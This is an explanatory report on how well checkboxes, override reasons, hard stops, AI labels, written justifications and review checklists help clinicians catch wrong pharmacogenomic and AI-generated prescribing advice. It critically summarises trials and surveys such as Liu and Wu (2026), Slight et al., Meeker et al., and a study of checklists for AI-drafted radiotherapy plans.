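The alerts in these clinics drew on known links between a gene and a drug. In *Pharmacogenomic augmented machine learning in electronic health record alerts*, Grant, Marrero-Polanco and colleagues (2024) instead asked clinicians about AI predictions. They surveyed 305 prescribers at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, about citalopram, an antidepressant that CYP2C19 helps break down. The prescribers read a short case in which they were about to order the drug, then rated the usability of three alerts from 0 to 100.

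- A generic warning that CYP2C19 variants can affect citalopram, similar to existing alerts, scored 56.
- A brief AI prediction of how likely citalopram was to work for this patient scored 76.
- The same prediction with a list of the main genetic markers behind it scored 62.

The survey measured what prescribers liked. The algorithm was hypothetical, and the researchers did not test whether any of the alerts improved prescribing or whether clinicians could spot a wrong prediction. The next step is to test the alerts in real clinics for their effects on burnout and patient outcomes, according to Mayo Clinic's *Mayo researchers develop AI-enhanced strategy to personalize medication alerts*.

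The favourite alert gave prescribers little information to check its prediction against. One wanted a link to the evidence. Another asked what a 74% chance of remission should be compared with, since a different drug might do better. The list of genes did not solve this problem, because several prescribers did not recognise the genes.

Prescribers who don't understand an alert may apply it too broadly or ignore it. One family doctor said he would probably switch to another drug if he saw a generic warning. If that drug triggered a similar alert, he would avoid the whole class of antidepressants or "just click something to get it to go away and prescribe anyway".

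Grant and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians with little experience of pharmacogenomics received genetic test results and then prescribed fewer drugs with predicted gene interactions, whether or not their patients had the risky genotypes. Some patients may therefore have missed a suitable drug that their test results gave no reason to avoid. A hospital that measured only how often its doctors avoided these drugs would record this as a success.

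## Acknowledgment checkboxes and statements of responsibility

An acknowledgment checkbox beside a genomic recommendation might read, "I have reviewed this recommendation and accept responsibility for the prescription." Hospitals hope the box will draw attention to the advice and remind prescribers that the decision is theirs. It also records that someone using the prescriber's account clicked it at a certain time, but not whether that person compared the genotype with the laboratory report or even read the recommendation.

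Some boxes exist mainly to document compliance. North Carolina's STOP Act limits opioid prescriptions, and prescribers interviewed for *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* described a prompt in the health record where they ticked yes or no to indicate whether they were complying with the act.

There is still a good case for a checkbox. It costs little to build, takes a second or two and works the same way for every drug. An auditor can count ticks across thousands of prescriptions, which is impossible with conversations between doctors and pharmacists. A required tick also makes a warning harder to miss, and warnings often help. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts and found that 58 reported better prescribing.

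It is less clear that the benefit comes from making doctors respond, because all four studies of passive alerts, which appear on the screen but need no response, found an improvement. The evidence is also weaker than the total suggests, because only 8 of the 13 randomized trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, most of which did not account for seasonal changes in prescribing. The review does not isolate the effect of adding a box to an existing alert.

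### A trial of responsibility statements

The closest test of an acknowledgment is an online experiment on diagnosis with AI advice. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned licensed physicians to four groups. After excluding nine who failed attention checks, they analysed 96 physicians, 24 in each group. Each diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination.

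For each case, the physicians gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. If the two diagnoses matched, the physicians moved on to the next case. If not, the software prompted them to keep or change their answer.

Before starting, physicians in the "full responsibility" group acknowledged a statement that full accountability rested with them, while those in the "equal responsibility" group acknowledged that they shared it with the AI's developers. The "dynamic responsibility" group received reminders of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received neither statements nor reminders.

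| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% (142 of 240) | 15.0 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% (143 of 240) | 19.3 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% (119 of 240) | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% (172 of 240) | 4.0 points |

Physicians who acknowledged full responsibility got one more diagnosis right in 240 than the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.9 to 9.8 percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a harm of similar size. The software repeated the message about responsibility during the cases, so these physicians had a stronger reminder than a single tick on an ordering screen would provide.

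The statement might have no effect because doctors already know that they are responsible for their diagnoses, and a reminder gives them no new information about the patient. A doctor who feels fully responsible for a clopidogrel prescription still has to know that the genotype \*2/\*17 makes the patient an intermediate metaboliser.

Sharing responsibility may have made physicians less accurate. The equal responsibility group was 9.6 points less accurate than the control group, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and its confidence was significantly further from its accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI, but this is a guess because they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Even so, hospitals should be cautious about adding a checkbox that tells prescribers the software vendor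 is equally accountable.

### Prompts that appear when the doctor and the AI disagree

The dynamic group had the most encouraging result in the trial. These physicians were 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), and they reported a lighter mental load, so the prompts do not seem to have burdened them. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. However, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the table looks like an average over each physician's ten cases. If so, a physician can have a small gap without knowing which of the ten answers are wrong.

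Better accuracy does not show that the prompts reduced automation bias. Physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so the whole gain could have come from accepting more good advice. Suppose the physicians were initially right in 55% of cases and the AI was right in 90%. The physician would be wrong and the AI right in about 40% of cases. Raising the adoption of correct advice by 31 percentage points in those cases would produce the entire 12.5-point gain, even if resistance to wrong advice did not change.

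The equal responsibility group also changed its diagnoses more often than the control group, with no significant difference from the dynamic group. Yet the dynamic group was 22 points more accurate than the equal responsibility group. Its prompts may have helped physicians judge when to switch and when to keep their original diagnosis. Testing this would require separate results for cases with right and wrong advice, which Liu and Wu's outcome measures do not provide.

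The trial has other weaknesses. With 24 physicians in each group, a few unusual physicians could noticeably shift the group's average. Ten cases are too few to show whether physicians would keep reading the prompts after several months. Liu and Wu filed their plan on a public platform before collecting data but registered the study as a clinical trial only afterwards. The journal's editor considered the risk of bias low but still advised readers to assess the claims about the main outcomes carefully.

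A disagreement prompt can work only when the software has two answers to compare. An ordinary genomic alert meets this condition because a doctor who orders clopidogrel for a poor metaboliser has already given an answer that conflicts with the software's. If an AI drafts the prescription and the doctor signs it, the doctor has given no separate answer to compare, so the prompt never appears. It also does not appear when the doctor and the AI have made the same mistake.

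### Whether recorded reasons are true

Hospitals have much more experience with asking clinicians why they overrode an alert than with asking them to tick a box accepting responsibility. The studies below concern alerts about drug interactions, allergies and doses in ordinary prescribing, not genomic advice or language models. They are useful here because researchers could compare what prescribers clicked with what the prescribers did.

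Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. To override an alert about a serious interaction, a prescriber had to choose a reason from a short menu. The researchers took the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, picked eight overrides at random from each, and judged 338 of the 496 overrides to be appropriate. They then read the patients' records to see what happened next.

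The override reason prescribers chose most often was "will monitor as recommended". Among the 121 appropriate overrides with this reason, the records showed that prescribers had ordered the monitoring in time in only 43 (35.5%). The deadlines were not strict. They allowed three weeks for a clotting test in patients on warfarin, for example, and 12 weeks for a lithium level. Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did what was needed more often, in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

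The reason "patient has already tolerated combination" held up best, in 63 of 78 cases, but the test for it was lenient. The researchers accepted the reason if the patient had taken the newer drug long enough for it to reach a steady level in the body, which shows that the patient had time to react badly but doesn't show whether they did.

Slight and colleagues chose the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so their figures may be worse than the average for all prescribers. Even so, a hospital that audited only the override log would have counted 121 patients as under observation when 78 of them were not getting the recommended test.

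Prescribers who enter no reason may still have had one. In the same study, prescribers chose "other" and typed nothing 80 times, although the software asked for details. The patients' notes contained a possible justification in 70 of those cases.

Requiring clinicians to type a reason does not ensure that they give one. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, analysed 291,890 overrides at six US medical centres for military veterans. Prescribers had to type a reason for overriding any "critical" alert, yet 53% of those fields were blank. The researchers think the system may have accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as an answer. Counting blank fields, two pharmacists judged only 20% of the entries for critical alerts useful for deciding whether to dispense the drugs. Some of the others were sarcastic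 or unintelligible.

Menus produce tidier records that may contain no more information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals offered staff 11 reasons for overriding an alert. Staff selected none of them for 37.7% of about 4.2 million overridden alerts, and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. Like an acknowledgment tick, that entry records who decided but not why. Staff rarely typed anything, and 68% of the entries they did type were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

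### What a poor reason says about the decision

A clinician who gives a false or empty reason for overriding a warning may still have made the right decision. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings. Clinicians overrode about 80% of them, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. A hospital that tried to lower its override rate for these warnings would mostly discourage good decisions.

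The same reason for overriding an alert can be sound for only some kinds of alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined overrides that intensive care staff had justified by calling the alert inaccurate. Reviewers checked 93 such overrides against the patients' charts.

| Type of alert | Overrides labelled "inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
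|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

All 15 interaction alerts that staff called inaccurate were accurate. Most concerned drug combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the staff may have felt safe because intensive care patients are constantly observed. If so, they used "inaccurate" to mean "manageable", which was not an option on the menu.

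This study also provides the best argument for keeping a record of overrides. The researchers found faults in the software and its data by reading them. For example, one patient's reaction to seafood had been recorded as an iodine allergy, so the software warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Similarly, if several prescribers marked a CYP2C19 alert as wrong, their responses could help a hospital find an error in its translation table.

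But somebody has to read the entries and act on them, and staff had corrected the allergy list in only one of the 48 allergy cases. The reason was also rarely used, by 22 of 493 clinicians and in 1% of all overrides, so most of the software's faults would not have been recorded this way.

### Repetition, and the extra work of saying no

People tend to respond less to a signal the more often it appears without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation, and it contributes to alert fatigue in hospitals. In the intensive care study, 493 clinicians overrode 26,501 alerts in five months, an average of about 54 each. If software is right 98% of the time, ticking a box without reading does no harm about 49 times out of 50 and lets an error through once.

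The evidence that habituation causes careless ticking is mostly indirect. High override counts could mean that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts, or that they read them and have learned that most are irrelevant. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians over time and see whether they get worse at catching wrong advice. The fields filled by pressing the space bar do suggest habituation, because they look as if clinicians had found the quickest way past the screen.

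Many systems also make it easier to accept advice than to reject it. In the software that Slight and colleagues studied, a prescriber who received an alert could cancel the order without explanation but had to choose a reason to continue. UCSF likewise asks for a reason only when a doctor declines a suggested genetic test. Requiring a reason only for disagreement seems natural if one assumes that the software is right.

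The extra work pushes clinicians toward the advice whether it is right or wrong. The clinicians in the earlier checklist example are right in 60% of cases unaided. Suppose that requiring them to give a reason for rejecting advice raises their adoption of correct advice from 70% to 75% and lowers their resistance to wrong advice from 50% to 40%. If the software is right 90% of the time, the requirement would prevent 18 errors per 1,000 decisions and cause six. If the software is right 70% of the time, it would prevent 14 and cause 18.

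A one-sided requirement can therefore improve prescribing while making automation bias worse. A hospital might reasonably accept that tradeoff for rules its pharmacists have checked, but the requirement would make little sense as a safeguard against over-reliance on a new AI tool.

Asking clinicians to explain only their rejections also means that the record contains no explanation for commission errors, in which they follow a bad recommendation. A hospital couldn't learn from its override log why these errors happened. Requiring the same short entry when clinicians accept a recommendation would close this gap, though it would add work to the many decisions in which the advice is right.

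### Hard stops

If prescribers click past a warning, a hospital can remove their ability to do so. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, distinguishes soft stops, which usually require only an acknowledgment before the user can proceed, from hard stops, which block the order. Some hard stops let the prescriber continue after a substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist.

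A randomized trial in Philadelphia shows how well blocking can work and what harm it can do. It tested an alert against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause bleeding. Between August 2006 and February 2007, 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres either received a "nearly hard stop" alert when they ordered one drug for a patient taking the other, or continued with usual care. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

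According to Penn Medicine, clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. Across the 194 hard-stop alerts, that difference means clinicians dropped about 85 more orders. But four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, and the University of Pennsylvania's review board ended the trial after six months. Penn Medicine reports that the delays harmed none of them. Bell and colleagues note that some of the problems involved clinicians accidentally stopping warfarin, which was not the alert's purpose.

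The trial measured compliance, not prescribing accuracy. It counted a clinician's decision to give up the antibiotic as a success even if the patient had an infection that needed it.

The result is also relevant to requiring reasons for overrides. Both groups received similar advice, and making it harder to refuse raised compliance about fourfold. Nothing suggests that this effect depends on the advice being correct, and a hard stop that clinicians cannot override would enforce a recommendation whether or not it was right.

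For genomic advice, blocking an order makes most sense where the rule is very reliable and the error could kill, as with a full dose of capecitabine for a patient whose laboratory report shows a faulty copy of DPYD. Even then, the prescriber needs a quick way to reach a pharmacist who can release the order. Blocking clopidogrel until a CYP2C19 result arrives would be much harder to defend, since under the UK guideline doctors should start treating a new stroke without waiting for the result. A hospital has little reason to attach a hard stop to an unchecked recommendation from a language model.

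### Labelling advice as AI-generated

Another inexpensive safeguard is to label recommendations as AI-generated, in the hope that clinicians will read them more sceptically. Experiments that vary the label but not the advice suggest that labelling changes opinions more than decisions.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to each of 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of each doctor's eight cases.

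Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they followed it just as much. The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy among radiologists or other doctors, while wrong advice lowered accuracy sharply in both groups. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis in both of the cases where the advice was wrong. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists after adding an "AI-generated" label might find that they were sceptical of the advice and wrongly conclude that the label was protecting patients.

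*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a newer randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. These similar rates don't show whether the physicians adopted the right recommendations.

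Both studies compared an AI label with a human one. A hospital usually has to choose between an AI label and no label, or needs a label that distinguishes a language model's advice from a fixed rule's, and these results don't settle whether either label would help. A label may still be worth adding because a careful reviewer can use it to decide what to check. For example, a pharmacist who knows that a language model wrote the recommendation has a reason to confirm that the cited guideline exists.

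### Why the law encourages boxes

Hospitals also add acknowledgment boxes to show regulators and courts that a person made the decision. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors. In the policy, the Federation holds that the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" but concedes that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. Ticking a box that says "I accept responsibility" records that the physician accepts this responsibility, but it doesn't make the system any easier to explain.

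US and European regulations call for more than an acknowledgment click. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device, but a federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets certain conditions. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. This condition concerns what the software shows clinicians, so ticking a box cannot satisfy it if the genotype and the guideline are missing from the screen.

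The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The act names automation bias, and under it overseers should be able to interpret the system's output and disregard or reverse it. An acknowledgment box might help a hospital document that oversight took place, but the act's requirements concern whether the person was able to oversee the system effectively.

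Liability may push doctors toward accepting AI advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes research in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the condition and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

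These scenarios concern doctors who rejected advice that turned out to be right. A doctor who thinks of them when a clopidogrel alert appears has a motive to comply, because if the patient had a heart attack after an override, there would be a dated record of the warning and the refusal. A written reason for the override adds the doctor's own words to that record. A feature meant to encourage independent judgement could therefore make doctors feel less safe exercising it.

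Other findings from the same line of research suggest ways to weaken that motive. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning the AI's error rate. The researchers also found that double-checking an AI's results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing a malpractice case, although Bettelheim notes that doctors may not have time to do so. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' performance data and limits, which prescribers could check before ticking the box.

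## Written justifications and structured review templates

A written justification or structured review template requires the clinician to supply information, not just click a box, and finding that information may expose a mistake. Suppose an AI misclassifies a patient with the CYP2C19 genotype \*2/\*17 as a normal metabolizer and recommends clopidogrel at the standard dose. If the template requires the genotype from the laboratory report, the doctor has to open that report, which contradicts the AI.

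Neither a written justification nor a structured template guarantees that the doctor will find the error. A doctor who has to justify the prescription might write "normal metaboliser", repeating the AI's mistake. A doctor filling in the template might copy the genotype from the AI's text, or copy \*2/\*17 correctly from the report without knowing that it means intermediate metabolism.

None of the studies below tested genomic advice. They covered other prescribing decisions, drug administration, radiotherapy, diagnosis and student exercises. Only the radiotherapy, dermatology and student experiments involved AI.

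### Clicking compared with typing

In a randomized trial of ordering software, Adelman and colleagues compared clicking with typing as ways to stop clinicians from entering orders in the wrong patient's record. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the screen would open, and a control group had no extra step. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% and typing cut them by 41%.

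In earlier work with the same measure, the researchers found 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. At that rate, the click would prevent about nine and typing about 24. A single click therefore had some benefit, at least when the facts to confirm were right beside it.

Typing also took longer than clicking, so the trial can't show whether the information or the delay made the difference. The trial's measure counts only orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then enters for another patient, so it misses mistakes that nobody noticed.

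Other evidence on typing is consistent with the trial but weaker. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near-miss orders fell by 35% during an eight-week project that used a similar step but had no randomized control group. AHRQ PSNet's *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* mentions another study in which showing the patient's photograph on the order screen, without any typing, also seemed to reduce these errors.

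Retyping a patient's details when reviewing genomic advice could alert a doctor who has the wrong record open. It would not help if someone had filed another patient's laboratory report in the right record, unless the form asked for the name printed on the report.

### Justifications that colleagues can read

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder et al., 2016) reports an 18-month randomized trial with 248 clinicians in 47 practices. In some practices, fixed-rule alerts required clinicians to write a justification for prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections when guidelines advise against them. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more in these practices than in the control practices, where it also fell.

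*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot for the trial and describes the prompt, which appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections. The prompt contained a short summary of the guideline, a field for a reason in the clinician's own words, and a notice that other clinicians could read the reason in the patient's record. If the clinician left the field blank, the software added the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." If the clinician cancelled the order, they did not have to write anything, and the software added nothing to the record.

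This prompt differs from the override reasons in the previous section mainly in that colleagues could see the answer. The researchers expected clinicians to care about their reputations and avoid decisions they would find hard to defend. But writing a reason also takes effort, and the alert reminded clinicians of the guideline. The 7.0-point difference includes all these effects, so a hospital that copied the text field but hid the answers from colleagues might not get the same result.

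The pilot found no benefit from the prompt. It involved 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Half received the prompt, and some in each half also received other interventions. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% of visits with the prompt and from 29.4% to 5.9% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29).

Persell and colleagues suspect that the clinicians prescribed more carefully because they knew they were in a study, or that those in the same clinic influenced one another. The study year also had only 46 inappropriate prescriptions, too few to rule out a worthwhile effect. The larger trial is better evidence because it randomized whole practices, so clinicians with and without the prompt did not work side by side.

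### What clinicians write

Later pilot studies at a Chicago health system attached similar prompts to orders for opioids, risky drug combinations in older adults and tests that older patients probably did not need. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* analysed the 560 reasons that 50 clinicians entered. The reasons averaged 28.7 characters, about the length of one entry, "has tried 4 other therapies". Others were as short as "anxiety" or "discussed", and versions of "benefits outweigh risk" were common.

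Three physicians rated whether each reason showed that the decision was clinically appropriate, and they judged 65% of the reasons uncertain. An auditor who read only these fields therefore usually couldn't have told a good decision from a bad one. The 65% isn't the share of decisions that were poor, because the raters saw only the typed reason and not the rest of the patient's record.

A prompt can be useful even when clinicians give thin reasons for going ahead with an order. The 560 reasons came only from clinicians who went ahead, because those who reconsidered and cancelled the order wrote nothing. A hospital therefore can't use written reasons to judge how many decisions a prompt changed.

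Like the override reasons described earlier, these entries revealed ways to improve the alerts. Some clinicians justified a test by citing a history of prostate cancer or a specific urinary symptom. If they had entered this information in the patient's list of diagnoses, the software would not have shown the alert.

### Which way the prompt pushes

The antibiotic prompt appeared only when a clinician was about to depart from a sound guideline. Antibiotics do not work against viruses, and the software did not show the prompt for patients with chronic conditions that made the guideline less applicable. Pushing clinicians toward the guideline was therefore likely to improve their decisions, so the researchers could treat a fall in prescribing as a success.

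When the AI's advice is wrong, the same prompt could deepen reliance on it, as requiring reasons only for overrides can. In the \*2/\*17 example, a doctor who read the laboratory report and chose ticagrelor would have to justify the choice to colleagues. If the doctor was too busy to write a reason, the correct decision would appear in the record as having no justification.

Meeker and colleagues tested the prompt only with sound advice, so they did not test whether it helps clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A hospital that wants clinicians to get better at this has to test the prompt with wrong advice as well.

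### General reminders and specific items

A checklist item can be a general reminder, such as "consider alternatives", or a specific task, such as "compare the name on the wristband with the name on the label". In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, nurses double-checked chemotherapy with one of two checklists. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports that nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that did not prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers and 80% with one that did. (ECRI is a US patient-safety organisation.)

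Specific items did not help with every type of error. Nurses using the two checklists did not differ significantly in how many pump-programming errors they found, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes checks that need only attention from those that need critical thinking. Comparing a set of prepared drugs with the prescription is mostly mechanical, whereas finding an error in the prescription itself takes judgement. By this distinction, comparing the genotype in an AI's recommendation with the one on the laboratory report is a mechanical check. Deciding whether a frail patient with kidney disease should take the recommended drug takes judgement, and a box labelled "clinical factors considered" would do little to help the doctor decide.

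The effect of a diagnostic checklist can depend greatly on the content of its items. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 90 medical students to diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness in different ways, all without AI. Some students had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. Others did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right answer for only half of the cases. A control group gave only a final diagnosis.

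| Help given | Correct diagnoses | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to list and rank diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt and a list without it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The general prompt produced no significant improvement. The list greatly improved accuracy when it contained the correct diagnosis. When it did not, students were slightly less accurate than the control group, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a list would improve accuracy overall if it contained the correct diagnosis in more than about 19% of cases.

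More worryingly, the students' confidence rose by about ten points with either kind of list, although the researchers had told them that the right diagnosis might be missing. A genomic template could mislead a prescriber in the same way. For example, its menu of drugs that block CYP2D6 might include paroxetine but omit bupropion, which also blocks the enzyme. A doctor who finds none of the patient's drugs on the menu may feel sure that the genetic prediction still holds.

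Other studies of diagnostic checklists have had mixed results. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to verify an electrocardiogram reading or a diagnosis of heart-valve disease. Verifying a diagnosis is closer to reviewing AI advice than diagnosing from scratch is, because the clinician already has an answer to check. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, also found gains in cardiology but describes a study in which a symptom checklist did no better than usual care.

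A checklist can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists for mental disorders were more accurate overall and made fewer unwarranted diagnoses. But they could also miss more disorders that were present, and they were more confident in their decisions. A review form for genomic advice might lead doctors to reject more correct recommendations as well as more incorrect ones.

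The evidence on prescribing checklists is sparse. *Elaboration and Validation of the Medication Prescription Safety Checklist* describes a before-and-after study on two children's wards in London. After staff began using a checklist to verify and correct prescriptions, the rate of technical errors fell from 10.8% to 7.3%. The most common errors had been omitted doses and missing contact details for the doctor. The rate of clinical errors did not change significantly (4.7% before and 5.5% after). The checklist may have made prescriptions more complete without improving the choice of treatment. A hospital could not detect this problem in a genomic template by counting how many fields its doctors filled in.

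### A checklist for AI-generated radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy study comes closest to testing a structured template for reviewing AI output. The Radiation Planning Assistant outlines a tumour and nearby organs, then drafts a treatment plan. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*, planted errors in some of its plans to see whether reviewers would catch them. They based their checklist on professional guidance and an analysis of how this tool could fail.

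Eight experienced physicists reviewed ten plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained an error, such as treatment on the wrong side of the body. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. The improvement was statistically significant, but some of it may have come from practice, because everyone used the checklist in the second round.

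Most of the physicists complained that the checklist was too long, and much of it repeated their normal review. The researchers cut it to 18 items focused on the tool's own likely failures. They then randomly assigned 14 medical physics residents to review ten plans with or without the shorter version. Residents with the checklist caught 21 of 30 errors (70%), compared with 21 of 40 (53%) for those without it.

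The percentages make this randomized result look more certain than it is. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The paper also gives an average of 2.9 errors caught out of five without the checklist, which is 58% rather than the reported 53%. Several residents left the checklist group before finishing, and if the less diligent ones were more likely to leave, the checklist would look more effective than it was.

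The physicists found 25% of the plans with a dose that was too high or too low without the checklist, and 75% with it. When a plan failed to cover the intended area around the tumour, 17% of the residents with the checklist noticed and none of those without it did, while all the physicists caught this error when they used their checklist. A checklist item can direct reviewers to the right part of a plan, but they still need to know what a correct plan looks like. A prescriber who has to enter a metaboliser status may similarly need a translation table or a pharmacist's help.

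Participants reported in a survey that the checklist did not lengthen their reviews, but the researchers did not time the reviews. The published results also cover only the errors that reviewers found, not the sound plans they rejected, so the results can't show whether the checklist improved decisions overall. Half of the plans contained errors, so the detection rates may be higher than they would be in routine use.

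### When checking becomes a formality

Clinicians may not carry out the checks that a form or policy requires. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids to patients, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the required double-check. They checked the dose most often, but only in 48% of cases. They might have done more if software had required an entry for every item, but some entries might have been meaningless, as with override reasons.

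Hospitals can also have high compliance without much benefit. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital, where policy required a second nurse to check certain drugs. The nurses nearly always complied, according to the study's abstract, which IVTEAM reproduces. But the second check was rarely independent and usually "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. Primed checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors than checks by one nurse. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

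This was an observational study, so nurses may have used double-checks for riskier doses, which would hide some of the benefit. The study still raises doubt about templates that show the AI's answer beside each empty field, because a doctor who reads "normal metaboliser" before opening the laboratory report is in much the same position as the primed nurse.

### Judging the AI's citations

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. The physicians also completed a review step that resembles a template. Before giving a final answer, they had to answer this question about each passage CORA cited: "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?"

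The ratings helped separate right advice from wrong advice. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supportive citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. But when physicians saw support for a wrong answer, it usually persuaded them, and they kept only 8 of 23 correct first answers.

| Physician's rating of the citations | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
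|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A source can cover the right disease and drug without supporting the recommendation. An AI that recommends clopidogrel for a patient with the \*2/\*17 genotype could cite a genuine CYP2C19 guideline, and a hurried doctor might accept the citation without finding the table row that contradicts the advice.

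Rejecting advice whenever its citations looked weak would have improved physicians' decisions only slightly. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both. Physicians ended up right in 141 of these. They would have been right in 146 if they had followed CORA only when a citation seemed to support its advice, and in 171 if they had always followed it, because CORA was right more often than they were.

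Every physician rated the citations, so these results can't show whether doing so made them more or less accurate. Separating the effect of the ratings from the effects of CORA's advice and a second look at the question would require a group that saw the same answers and citations but skipped the ratings. Rating the citations might have protected some right answers by making physicians read the sources. It might also have done harm, since a physician who has just marked a citation "supports" may find it awkward to reject the answer.

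The link between supportive citations and abandoned answers is also uncertain. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations to the wrong answers. Physicians saw CORA's answer before they rated its sources, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the sources more generously. Because there were only 23 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of right answers that physicians kept is wide, from 17.2% to 52.6%.

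### Reflection before a final answer

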